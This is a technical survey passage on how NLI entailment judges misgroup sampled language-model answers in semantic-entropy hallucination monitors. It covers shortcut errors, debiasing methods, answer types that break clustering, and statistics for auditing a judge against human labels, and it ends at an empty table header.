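McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models label a hypothesis as entailed whenever all its words appear in the premise. They also tested two narrower shortcuts. The subsequence shortcut accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise, and the constituent shortcut accepts any complete phrase or clause from it. Their test set, HANS, has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. The premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the templates, but a model using the shortcuts would predict entailment in all of them.

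After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT, a Google language model from 2018, scored 84.1% on the MNLI test set and got nearly all of the true entailments in HANS right. On the non-entailments, where guessing would score 50%, it averaged about 16% for word overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS and linguists 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on entailments and non-entailments, so the shortcuts probably don't explain their errors.

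Training on MNLI does little to discourage the overlap shortcut. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support it and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the contradicting examples, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model can handle them with a separate rule about negation.

The two-way test should block most of these errors. The shortcut works in reverse only if the two sentences have practically the same words:

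| Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | BERT's accuracy | Words the reverse direction adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist | The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | None |
| The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | 0% | "were", "by" |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists | The presidents saw the tourists | 39% | "doctors", "and" |
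| The managers near the scientist shouted | The scientist shouted | 6% | "managers", "near" |

Only two of the fifteen non-entailment templates in HANS, swapped roles and misread passives, have the same content words in the premise and the hypothesis. In the other thirteen, reversing the pair gives a hypothesis with content the premise lacks, so word overlap is much less likely to make the model accept it. An overall HANS score is therefore a poor guide to false merges, and the results for swapped roles and misread passives are more useful to an auditor.

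The two-way test does not catch swapped roles. Reversing a pair gives another pair of the same kind, so 0% accuracy means that BERT predicted entailment in both directions almost every time. As a judge, it would have put "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators" in one cluster. Sampled answers probably swap roles only for some questions. "Who sued Apple?" fixes the roles and leaves one name to fill in, but a question about what happened between two companies, or which of two rivers is longer, can have answers that reverse them.

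DeBERTa-class models do much better on HANS than BERT did. In *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025), a DeBERTa-large model scored 79.1% overall. If it got nearly all the entailments right, as most models do, it got only about 58% of the non-entailments right. It had also been trained on ANLI, a dataset written to fool existing models, so a judge trained on MNLI might do worse. The same paper also reports on a version of DeBERTa-large trained to mark the relevant words in the premise. That version was nearly as accurate on ANLI (65.8% against 68.1%) but scored only 33.0% on HANS, so an auditor may learn little about shortcuts from a model's accuracy on an ordinary benchmark.

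*Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) reports that an NLI model gave high entailment probabilities based on shared wording, even for meaningless sentences. None of these results includes an error rate for DeBERTa-large-MNLI on sentences with swapped roles.

**Prompted language models.** *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on HANS and other NLI datasets. The models did rather poorly on HANS without examples in the prompt. One example improved their accuracy considerably, and the gains levelled off at about ten. These models were not instruction-tuned, so current chat models may not need examples, but auditors should still check whether a judge's prompt includes any.

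Madaan and colleagues also read 40 of the largest Llama model's errors on MNLI, and in every case the correct label was to some degree open to interpretation. With a judge that strong, the remaining benchmark errors may be due more to the labels than to shortcuts. Frontier models of late 2026 would very probably get swapped roles right. However, a monitor can make up to 90 calls per question, which is a strong incentive to use a small model.

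**The question in the input.** *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* found that putting each sampled answer into a "Question: ... Answer: ..." template lowered the judge's entailment probabilities and raised entropy even for almost identical answers. The overlap shortcut predicts the opposite, because including the question adds identical words to both texts. The paper attributed the result to a format unlike anything in MNLI and turned the template off by default.

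The original semantic entropy method also adds the question, though without those labels, so an auditor can't assume that adding it is harmless. The result also shows that an effect on real answers can go in the opposite direction from the one predicted from NLI benchmarks.

### Negation

Negation words are among the strongest cues for contradiction in both SNLI and MNLI, but each word is fairly rare. None of the five strongest contradiction cues in MNLI appears in more than 7.6% of the contradictions. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the top contradiction cues for a model given only the hypothesis were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". The model's average confidence was 0.84 for contradiction cues, 0.62 for neutral ones and 0.58 for entailment ones.

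A negation in the premise may also be a cue. The 133 MNLI pairs mentioned above include "I don't care" followed by "I care". McCoy and colleagues point out that a model could learn from such pairs to predict a contradiction whenever only the premise contains a negation.

These two shortcuts would push the model towards contradiction whenever exactly one of two answers contains a negation word. "The bridge is not open" and "The bridge is closed" mean the same thing, but the negation is in the hypothesis in one call and in the premise in the other, so either shortcut would be enough to put the answers in separate groups. For "The bridge is open" and "The bridge is not open", the same shortcuts lead to the right decision and counteract the effect of high word overlap. If this is right, ordinary negation causes false alarms more often than it hides disagreement.

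Disagreements without a common negation word such as "not" are more worrying. "The minister confirmed the leak" and "The minister denied the leak" differ by only one word, so the overlap shortcut could lead a model to predict entailment in both directions, with no negation cue to prevent this. No benchmark result cited here tests that pair.

*Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* reports a related error: NLI models and language models both tended to treat what a person said or believed as fact. For example, the NLI model labeled "The man anticipated cold weather on his trip" as entailing that the cold weather came. The reverse call in the two-way test should usually catch this error and keep the two statements apart, because cold weather on a trip doesn't suggest that anyone anticipated it. The NLI model also sometimes treated a clause after "even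 though" as if the sentence denied it, which could split two equivalent answers if only one of them uses the phrase.

### Numbers, dates and names

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes an NLI judge that, when grouping sampled answers, put numerals and number words in different clusters and wrongly accepted nearby dates as equivalent. *Anchor and Check* reports wrong merges involving names in its audit of sampled answers, but limits its conclusions to the small entailment model it used.

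The two-way test doesn't help with dates and names because the difference is the same in both directions. "The treaty dates from 1848" and "The treaty dates from 1849" differ in one token whichever comes first, so a judge that misses the difference in one direction will probably miss it in the other. If the judge fails to match "12" with "twelve" in either direction, the test puts the two answers in separate groups.

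The training data may explain part of this. Gururangan and colleagues found that crowd workers often wrote a true hypothesis by replacing an exact number with "some" or "at least". A model trained on such pairs learns to treat a vague quantity as a sign of entailment, but may get few examples that require comparing two exact numbers. For names, the overlap shortcut may apply to word fragments, since these models split rare words into pieces and similar names can share some of them. Both explanations are guesses, and the *MERGE* test can't settle the second because it leaves out words that the model splits, which probably excludes many unusual names.

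These errors matter more than the share of numbers, dates and names in ordinary text suggests, because in an answer to a factual question they are often the only part that doesn't repeat the question. A model that is making up a date will probably produce several plausible years close together, and this judge is likely to merge them.

Normalisation can fix the simplest cases. The monitor converts "twelve" to 12 and dates to a standard form, then compares the values directly and leaves only the remaining text to the judge. This works less well for names, because one person can have several correct names and different people can have nearly identical ones.

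### Rewordings that change the verdict

Some errors don't depend on any particular cue. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, tested whether NLI models give the same label when the hypothesis changes in wording but not in meaning. They used the two-way test itself to decide which rewordings counted as equivalent:

1. Take a premise and hypothesis that the NLI model labels correctly.
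2. Ask a language model, flan-t5-xl, to rephrase the hypothesis.
3. Keep the rewording only if the same NLI model finds that it and the original entail each other. Repeat until there are five.
4. Put each rewording in place of the hypothesis and see whether the label against the premise changes.

For instance, the premise "There were beads of perspiration on his brow" entails "Sweat built up upon his face", so it should also entail "The sweat had built up on his face".

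They tested six models trained on MNLI. The table gives the percentage of examples in which at least one of the five rewordings changed the label:

| Model | MNLI | SNLI | ANLI (range over three rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-base | 13.8 | 17.0 | 48.5–53.2 |
| DeBERTa-large | 11.5 | 13.4 | 37.9–44.7 |
| DeBERTa-xlarge | 11.5 | 14.7 | 30.7–46.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 11.6 | 15.0 | 35.0–45.0 |
| BART-large | 12.4 | 15.5 | 42.9–51.9 |
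| DistilBART | 16.8 | 23.7 | 52.3–57.5 |

The average was 12.9% on MNLI and 23.7% on the two datasets the models had not trained on. Larger models were only slightly more consistent on MNLI. The ANLI figures are less informative, because the models got at most 53% of those examples right to begin with and some of the correct labels were probably lucky guesses.

Arakelyan and colleagues also report that more than half of the changes went to the opposite label. This is misleading because they counted every change from neutral, which has no opposite. Among MNLI entailments, 13.4% changed label but only 2.8% became contradictions. A change to neutral affects a monitor the same way as a change to contradiction, since either removes the entailment and splits the pair.

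This experiment directly challenges semantic entropy. If two texts have the same meaning, anything that entails one must entail the other. The models classified the original hypothesis and its rewording as entailing each other, but gave them different labels against the same premise. At least one of those classifications must be wrong. The error is usually in the rewording's label, because the original's label was correct and two human annotators judged 99% of 100 sampled rewordings equivalent to the originals.

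Suppose that p, h and h′ are three sampled answers with the same meaning, and p is the first member of a cluster. The judge matches h to p but fails to match h′ to p, so h′ starts its own cluster. The judge would match h′ to h, but the algorithm never compares them. If h had come first, all three could have ended up in the same cluster.

The failure rate for a single comparison is lower than the table's figure, because each example had five chances to fail. If the rewordings failed independently, DeBERTa-large's 11.5% on MNLI would mean that each failed about 2.4% of the time. Grouping ten equivalent answers takes nine comparisons in two directions, or eighteen calls. At 2.4% per call, the judge would wrongly split about 36% of such sets. This estimate is rough, since the experiment used NLI pairs rather than sampled answers and did not reword the premise.

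The experiment also leaves out some errors, because step 3 discards any true paraphrase that the model doesn't recognise. Each of those would be a false split in a monitor.

The human check supports the two-way test, since nearly every pair the test accepted was equivalent. But those pairs came from a model told to paraphrase, so few of them differed in meaning. Sampled answers include competing answers with different meanings, and the *Anchor and Check* audit found that 8% of merges were wrong.

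*MERGE* found a similar inconsistency in 2025 with a gentler test. It replaced a word that appeared in both the premise and the hypothesis, such as "girl", with another plausible word, so the reasoning stayed the same. Each original pair had at least 20 variants. Most models were about as accurate on individual variants as on the originals, but they got some variants of a pair right and others wrong. When a pair counted as correct only if a minimum percentage of its variants were correct, most models matched their original accuracy only if that minimum was about 50% or lower.

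Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9b, prompted with six examples, generally did worse than the fine-tuned NLI models, so small prompted models are not an obvious improvement. These results suggest that a monitor's judge could group two answers correctly for one question and wrongly for another that differs only in its subject.

### What debiased training achieved

One remedy is to add training examples that contradict the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like sentences to MNLI, about 8% of its size. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. It got all the swapped-role pairs right even when the added data left out the swapped-role template and included only others.

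After training on the added data, BERT overcorrected on some true entailments that the data didn't include. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 3% on pairs such as "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" and "The banker ran", and from 100% to 0% on true passives such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". Switching from active to passive is an ordinary way to paraphrase an answer, so a judge trained like this could stop merging answers with swapped roles but start splitting equivalent ones.

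Removing the examples that give the label away doesn't work well either. Gururangan and colleagues note that if you delete every contradiction containing "no", the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailment examples and becomes a new cue.

Other methods change the training objective. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) trains the model to explain the premise P, given the hypothesis H and the label y:

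$$\log p(P \mid y, H) = \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid P, H)\; p(P \mid H)}{p(y \mid H)}$$

The denominator is the probability of the label given the hypothesis alone, so the objective penalises a model for predicting the label without using the premise. In one version, a second classifier learns to predict the label from the hypothesis, and training adjusts the shared hypothesis encoder to make that prediction harder. This may also remove information that a judge needs, because words such as "not" are part of the hypothesis's meaning as well as cues to the label.

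Product-of-experts training takes another approach. It multiplies the main model's probabilities by those of a biased model that sees only the shortcut:

$$p(y \mid P, H) \propto p_{\text{main}}(y \mid P, H)\; p_{\text{bias}}(y \mid H)$$

If the biased model already predicts the right label, the main model learns little from that example. Suppose the right label is "contradiction", the biased model gives it a probability of 0.84, and the main model is undecided among the three labels. The error that drives learning falls from 0.67 to 0.16, so the example has about a quarter of its usual influence. After training, only the main model makes predictions. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* reports a small loss of accuracy on SNLI, 0.20 percentage points.

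The effect on HANS is much larger but uneven. *UNMASK* (2026) gives BERT's accuracy on the non-entailments, averaged over three training runs:

| Training method | Word overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| Product of experts | 54.3% | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| Product of experts with reweighted groups | 55.5% | 19.3% | 34.7% |

Even the best method here got almost half of the word-overlap pairs wrong. Results also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of about 19 points on word-overlap pairs for both product-of-experts methods. Another run of the same method could behave quite differently, so an auditor has to test the particular model in use.

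These methods kept accuracy on true entailments above 97%, but LEACE, which erases a chosen feature from a model's internal representations, reduced BERT's to 72%. A judge that recognised entailment that often in each direction, independently, would split 48% of equivalent pairs.

These debiasing results come from NLI benchmarks, so their effect on clusters is an inference. They also address word overlap and cues in the hypothesis, because tests for those already existed. Most of the wrong merges that researchers have seen among sampled answers involve dates and names, errors that neither HANS nor the hypothesis-only tests were designed to measure.

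## Kinds of answers that the judge groups badly

Some of the judge's errors come from learned shortcuts, and others arise because sampled answers are very different from the pairs in NLI datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, annotators wrote each hypothesis in response to its premise, so the pair usually has a clear label. A monitor instead gives the judge two answers that a language model wrote independently. These may be single words, paragraphs, plans or code, and they often partly overlap without either entailing the other.

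The best-known experiments avoided much of this mismatch by keeping answers short. Farquhar and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", and the answers averaged 96 characters. In their biography test, they told GPT-4 to answer in as few words as possible because it otherwise tended to give long, convoluted and heavily hedged answers. A system that gives users long answers must either have the judge compare texts of a kind these experiments avoided or score short answers that users never see.

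Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, used DeBERTa-large to group answers to questions but switched to a prompted language model for incomplete sentences, because NLI models are trained on complete ones. *SeSE* (2025) found that DeBERTa did poorly at judging whether a long response entails a short claim. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* found that an NLI judge may put differently worded refusals in separate groups.

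### Answers that differ in precision

Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which the monitor flagged a correct answer. Asked "When was BSkyB's digital service launched?", Llama 2 Chat 70B answered "1 October 1998"; the reference answer was 1998. Of the three sampled answers in the example, two gave the full date and one gave only the year. The judge put the year in a separate cluster, so the monitor predicted a confabulation, while naive entropy, which skips the grouping, did not predict one.

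The judge did what the two-way test requires. "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but "1998" doesn't entail "1 October 1998", so the test separates the two answers. That separation is useful when someone asks when a lease expires, because they need the day, and a model that is sure only of the year is uncertain about something important. The day probably doesn't matter to someone asking when a television service started. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that the separation would have been correct in some contexts but was too sensitive here.

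The score doesn't show whether answers conflict or only differ in detail. If six of ten answers give the full date and four give only the year, the discrete score is 0.673. If the answers split evenly between two different years, it is 0.693.

Extra details have the same effect. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* found that when correct answers naming Canberra added different details, the judge could split them into so many groups that the entropy was nearly at its maximum. The paper's monitor therefore extracts a short answer from each response and groups those instead. This is a good fix for questions with a short answer, but the monitor then ignores any disagreement in the rest of the response.

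Another option is the looser matching rule that Farquhar and colleagues used for the biographies, which treats two answers as equivalent if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. They loosened the rule because DeBERTa missed slightly more true matches than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Under this rule, "1998" matches "1 October 1998". But "1998" also matches "3 March 1998", so even if the judge makes no mistakes, the clusters can depend on which answer comes first, as in the earlier example with "2000".

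A prompted judge can at least take instructions about precision. *Calibrated?* (2026), which tests language models on medical questions, tells its judge to group answers that have the same core clinical idea, even if they differ in level of detail, and answers that recommend the same drug or drug class. Ibuprofen and naproxen belong to one class, so answers recommending them could share a cluster. Grouping them is reasonable if the question is about the type of treatment, but it hides a disagreement if the patient can take only one of them.

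*Calibrated?* argues that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable grouping, not a uniquely correct one. That is true, but two reasonable groupings of the same ten answers can give scores of 0 and 0.693, so an alarm threshold chosen under one may be useless under the other.

### Long answers

Longer answers can differ in more details, and the two-way test requires all of them to match. Suppose a model knows ten facts about a person and includes each one in an answer with probability one half. Two answers then contain the same selection once in 1,024 pairs, and ten sampled answers are all different 96% of the time. A perfect judge would then put them in ten clusters, giving the maximum score of 2.303, even though the model never contradicted itself.

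Farquhar and colleagues saw this problem with their biographies. When they regenerated a sentence, it might describe the person's family one time and their profession the next, so they scored single claims instead. Most of the errors in that procedure came from questions that were poorly aimed at the claim.

*Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) studied one-sentence outputs and found that the number of clusters rose with average answer length, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD, a question set based on Wikipedia. As the number of clusters approaches the number of samples, M, the discrete score approaches a constant, log M, and can no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. The version that uses the model's probabilities turns back into naive entropy. The correlation doesn't prove that the judge splits equivalent answers, because uncertainty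 may make a model's answers both longer and more varied in meaning.

Their remedy, Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy (SNNE), drops the clusters and uses a graded similarity f between every pair of answers:

$$S_i = e^{f_{i1}/\tau} + \dots + e^{f_{in}/\tau}, \qquad \mathrm{SNNE} = -\,\frac{\log S_1 + \dots + \log S_n}{n}$$

Here n is the number of sampled answers, fᵢⱼ is the similarity of answers i and j given the question, and τ controls how much the closest neighbours dominate. For each answer, the method adds up its similarity to all the answers, itself included, on an exponential scale and takes the logarithm. It then averages over the answers and reverses the sign. For example, if the judge puts ten answers in ten clusters and τ is 1, SNNE is −3.12 when every pair has a similarity of 0.8. It rises to −2.62, which means more uncertainty, when every pair has a similarity of 0.2. The discrete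 score is 2.303 in both cases.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on five question-answering, two summarization and two translation datasets. For summarization and translation, they used the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if a system refuses outputs at random and 1 if it refuses them in the best possible order.

| Task | Model | Measure | Discrete semantic entropy | SNNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
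| Questions | Llama2-7B | AUROC | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Questions | Phi-3-mini | AUROC | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Summaries | Phi-3-mini | Rejection ratio | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Translations | Phi-3-mini | Rejection ratio | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The answers to questions were short, averaging 4.1 words for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.9 for Phi-3-mini, against 2.3 for the older Llama2-7B. Discrete semantic entropy still worked fairly well on them, so it was clearly far from constant. Its collapse to a constant value better explains the results on summaries, where SNNE gained most.

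The similarity measure in these results was ROUGE-L, which counts the words two texts share in the same order. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced it with DeBERTa's entailment scores, the rejection ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.57 on summaries and from 0.75 to 0.73 on translations, so counting shared words worked better than the entailment model on these longer outputs. The comparison on questions may favour ROUGE-L, because word overlap with the reference also decided which answers counted as correct. Nguyen and colleagues did not test outputs of several sentences.

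Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, kept the entropy formula but changed how answers are grouped. They regard clustering by NLI alone as fragile when answers vary in length, so they merge exact matches first, then answers with similar embeddings, and use an NLI model to compare the rest. A last step revises borderline pairs. On 500 SQuAD questions with the supporting passage supplied, AUROC rose from 0.614 to 0.730 for Llama3-8B and from 0.533 to 0.706 for Qwen3-14B. Without the passage, the gains on SQuAD and TriviaQA were between 1.6 and 4.2 points. The larger gains are noisier because hallucinations were rare when the models had the passage.

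### Plans and code

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, measured how much a model's advice changes when given the same crisis again. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to advise the US president in a fictional confrontation with China over Taiwan. Each recommendation was a short paragraph, and the main experiments drew 20 responses per simulation.

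In preliminary tests, they grouped the responses by two-way entailment, with a classifier fine-tuned on MNLI. Their inconsistency score was

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(n-|C_i|\right)}{n^2-n}$$

where Cᵢ is the cluster that contains response i. This is the share of response pairs that fall in different clusters, so it is 0 if all n responses are equivalent and 1 if no two are. The scores came out so high that they could not tell models or experiments apart. Shrivastava and colleagues give no figures for these tests. They think the models rarely produced truly equivalent responses, because each response had several sentences and its own mix of information.

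The looser rule from the biography test didn't help. It still needs entailment in one direction, and the classifier labelled most pairs neutral in both. The ten-fact example above shows why this is likely. One answer includes every fact in the other in only about 11% of pairs, so even a perfect judge would label the remaining 89% neutral in both directions.

The responses did differ, so the judge may have been right about most pairs, but a yes-or-no test of equivalence doesn't measure how much they differed. Shrivastava and colleagues switched to a score based on BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their embeddings. In one pair from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an inconsistency score of 0.25, both responses recommended expressing regret, proposing talks and holding the current position. In a pair from GPT-4o mini, with a score of 0.72, one response recommended sending more ships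 to ensure overwhelming force and the other recommended moving the fleet away. Two-way entailment would separate the responses in both pairs and count the two differences as equal.

Code is a different problem, because small changes in the text can alter what a program does. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) reports that DeBERTa grouped code inconsistently, and suggests that entailment models may respond to surface similarity instead of function. If so, we should expect them to group two functions that differ only in "<" and "<=", even though these can return different results, and to separate a loop from a built-in call that adds up the same list. Where it is safe to run the code, comparing outputs on the same inputs is probably a much better test than using an entailment model.

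### Garbled text

High sampling temperatures can produce answers with no clear meaning. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy did worse at high temperatures on CoQA than length-normalised entropy, which needs no judge. To find out why, they labelled 100 of the judge's decisions by hand at a temperature of 1.5. The judge was right on 61%, compared with over 92% at lower temperatures. With 100 cases, the margin of error is about ten points either way, which is too small to explain the drop.

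Many of these answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the supplied passage. Kuhn and colleagues don't say whether the judge mostly merged or split them. It could merge them because they share vocabulary, or fail to predict entailment because they have no clear meaning. The human labels are presumably less reliable here too, since it is hard to say whether two nonsensical answers mean the same thing.

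Most monitors sample at temperatures below 1.5. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and excluded the least likely words at each step, which makes garbled answers less common. The 2023 models were also much weaker than current ones. The result matters mainly for monitors of small models, and for anyone who raises the temperature to get more varied samples.

### Questions with several right answers

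Some questions have many acceptable answers, and a model can vary among them without being wrong. Ilia and Aziz use the question "What is a date?", which could be about a fruit, a calendar day or a romantic meeting. A model that gives each of these answers a third of the time has high semantic entropy although all its answers are fine, while a model that repeats one nonsensical answer has low entropy. The judge groups the answers correctly in both cases, and the mistake is to use the entropy to decide whether the answers are wrong.

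McCabe and colleagues built POTATO, a set of 131 questions in which one question can have up to 722 acceptable categories of answer. If a model chose evenly among 722 right answers, ten samples would all differ 94% of the time and get the maximum score. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses semantic entropy to measure creativity, so a high score there is a good result.

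Ilia and Aziz propose to measure adequacy instead of agreement. A second model looks at each sampled answer and decides whether it is an adequate response under any plausible reading of the question. The confidence score, PROBAR, is the share of answers that pass:

$$\mathrm{PROBAR}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\,a(x,y_n)=\text{adequate}\,\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to y_N are the sampled answers, and the bracket is 1 if the judge, a, finds the answer adequate and 0 otherwise. The experiments used OPT models on two question sets and on next-word prediction. PROBAR predicted errors better than semantic entropy did, on both ambiguous and unambiguous prompts.

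But this makes the judge's task harder, because deciding whether an answer is adequate often requires knowledge of the right answer, while deciding whether two answers match does not. On one of the question sets the judge had a supporting passage, but on the other, AmbigQA, it had to rely on what it had learned in training. A small judge may not have learned enough to check a much stronger model this way.

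It is also unclear how often ambiguity raises the score in practice. If it usually did, semantic entropy would be good at identifying ambiguous questions. Vashurin and colleagues found that semantic entropy was close to chance on AmbigQA, as described earlier, but much better on questions from which they had removed information, with an AUROC of 0.74 for the same small Gemma model. Perhaps the model usually answers only one reading of an ambiguous question. Or it may have lacked the knowledge to answer many of the questions, which would raise entropy on the unambiguous ones too.

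### The question and the length limit

The judge needs the question to interpret short answers. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), which groups answers by embeddings instead of entailment, adds the question for the same reason.

Adding the question to each answer can also cause errors. If the question has twelve words and each answer has one, the two texts share twelve of their thirteen words even when the answers differ, which could favour false merges. The template test in the previous section found more splits instead. The net effect probably depends on the model and the format, so an auditor should compare the clusters with and without the question.

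Rewriting each answer as a full statement may work better than either. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes doing this to check answers against documents. The question "What is the capital of France?" and the answer "Paris" become "The capital of France is Paris", which looks much more like an NLI hypothesis. However, this requires another model, and the judge would treat any rewriting mistake as part of the answer.

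Adding the question also leaves less room for the answers, since the question appears twice in every pair. Vashurin and colleagues cut NLI pairs to 100 tokens in some runs. If the software trims both texts equally and uses three tokens as markers, 48 tokens remain for each text. With a 30-token question and 30-token answers, the judge then receives only the first 18 tokens of each answer. If the question has 48 tokens or more, the judge receives neither answer and compares the question with itself.

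Truncation should therefore mostly cause false merges, because answers that differ only near the end become identical. Responses that reason first and give the answer last are especially at risk. If the software instead cuts the end of the combined input, the second text loses its answer first, and when the monitor swaps the order, the other text does. Short trivia questions will rarely reach a limit of 100 tokens, but a monitor that includes a supporting passage or compares whole paragraphs easily could. The software may give no warning, so the monitor should record how many pairs are cut.

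The table lists the likely error for each type of answer and what an auditor would see in the clusters. Where researchers haven't measured the direction of the errors, the entry is an inference.

| Type of answer | Expected error | Effect on the score | What the clusters look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact, different precision | False split, if the detail doesn't matter | Raises it | A vague answer and a compatible exact one are in separate clusters |
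| Same fact, under a rule that ignores detail | False merge | Lowers it | One cluster contains a vague answer and exact answers that conflict |
| Long sentences and summaries | Splits over minor details | Raises it towards log M | Most answers are alone, for easy and hard questions alike |
| Plans of several sentences | Small and large differences count the same | Raises it to near the maximum | Almost every answer is alone, whichever model wrote it |
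| Code | Both kinds | Either way | Clusters follow the look of the code, not its output |
| Garbled text | Unknown mix of both kinds | Unclear | A human reader can't explain the grouping |
| Several right answers | None, but the score is misleading | High | Each cluster holds a different acceptable answer |
| Short answers without the question | Probably false split | Raises it | "Paris" and the full sentence are in separate clusters |
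| Pairs over the length limit | False merge | Lowers it | One large cluster contains answers that differ only near the end |

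## Measuring the judge against human labels

An auditor who knows which way a judge tends to err on long answers or dates still needs human labels to find out how often it errs in a particular monitor. People produce these labels by reading pairs of answers and deciding for themselves whether the two mean the same thing.

### Drawing and labelling the pairs

A sound check goes roughly like this:

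1. Save the question, the answers and the judge's verdict in both directions from the monitor's own traffic. Benchmark questions are a poor substitute, because the error rate depends on the topic, the length of the answers and the sampling temperature.
2. Draw one set of pairs that the judge called equivalent and a separate set that it called different. A single random draw could contain very few of the rarer kind.
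3. Mix the two sets, shuffle them and hide the verdicts. The labellers see only the question and the two answers.
4. Have at least two people label every pair independently as "same", "different" or "can't tell". Give them written rules for predictable problems, such as a year against a full date, or two refusals in different words.
5. Record how often the labellers agree, and only then let a third person settle the disagreements.
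6. Report false merges and false splits as separate rates.

It's best to take only one pair from each question. If the judge confuses "kiwano" with "kiwi" once, it will probably do so in many of that question's 45 pairs. If a sample has n pairs, m from each question, and errors within a question have a correlation of ρ, the sample is equivalent to only about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent pairs. With a correlation of 0.5, 300 pairs made up of 10 from each of 30 questions are equivalent to about 55 independent pairs.

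The usual measure of agreement between labellers is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. If both people call 95% of pairs equivalent, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, so 95% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.47.

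Labelling mistakes matter a lot when the judge's own errors are rare. Suppose 90% of pairs are equivalent, the judge is perfect, and the labellers wrongly mark 1% of the equivalent pairs as different. The judge would then appear to merge about 8% of different pairs. Every apparent false merge therefore needs rechecking, preferably by someone new who sees it mixed with ordinary pairs and doesn't know which are which.

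### Why accuracy alone misleads

If 95% of the pairs are equivalent, a judge that labels every pair "equivalent" is 95% accurate. But it merges every pair of different answers, so the uncertainty score is always zero and the monitor never raises an alarm.

Sampling by verdict avoids this trap but needs one more step. It measures how many of the judge's merges are wrong, whereas a false-merge rate is the share of truly different pairs that the judge merges. To convert one into the other, let M be the share of all pairs that the judge calls equivalent, a the share of those that are really different, and b the share of judged-different pairs that are really equivalent:

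$$\text{false-merge rate} = \frac{Ma}{Ma + (1-M)(1-b)}, \qquad \text{false-split rate} = \frac{(1-M)\,b}{(1-M)\,b + M(1-a)}$$

Suppose the judge calls 90% of pairs equivalent. The auditor labels 300 of those pairs and finds 3 wrong (1%), then labels 300 pairs the judge called different and finds 60 wrong (20%). Accuracy over all pairs is 97.1% and the false-split rate is 2.2%, but the false-merge rate is 10.1%, meaning the judge merges about one in ten pairs of different answers. An auditor who looked only at the overall accuracy or the 1% error rate among pairs judged equivalent would have no reason to suspect this.

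### How many pairs to label

Most published checks give a percentage without a margin of error, and the margins are often wide. The Wilson interval is a good default for an error rate p̂ found in n independent pairs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The *Anchor and Check* audit found 16 errors in 200 merged pairs, a rate of 8%, with an interval of about 5% to 12.6%. If an auditor finds no errors in n pairs, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. With no errors in 300 pairs, the rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%.

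In the example above, the 3 wrong merges in 300 have an interval of 0.3% to 2.9%. With the other figures held fixed, the conversion formula turns this into a false-merge rate between 4% and 25%. This rate is the most important number, and it is still very uncertain after 600 labels because different answers are rare in this traffic and wrongly merged ones are even rarer.

Leaving out pairs with identical wording is an easy improvement, since they can hardly be false merges. If two thirds of the merged pairs are identical strings, the same wrong merges make up 3% of the remaining pairs, or about 9 in 300. The range for the false-merge rate then narrows to 6–17%.

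### What the existing checks found

Four studies compared a judge with human labels:

| Study | Judge | Material | Labellers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
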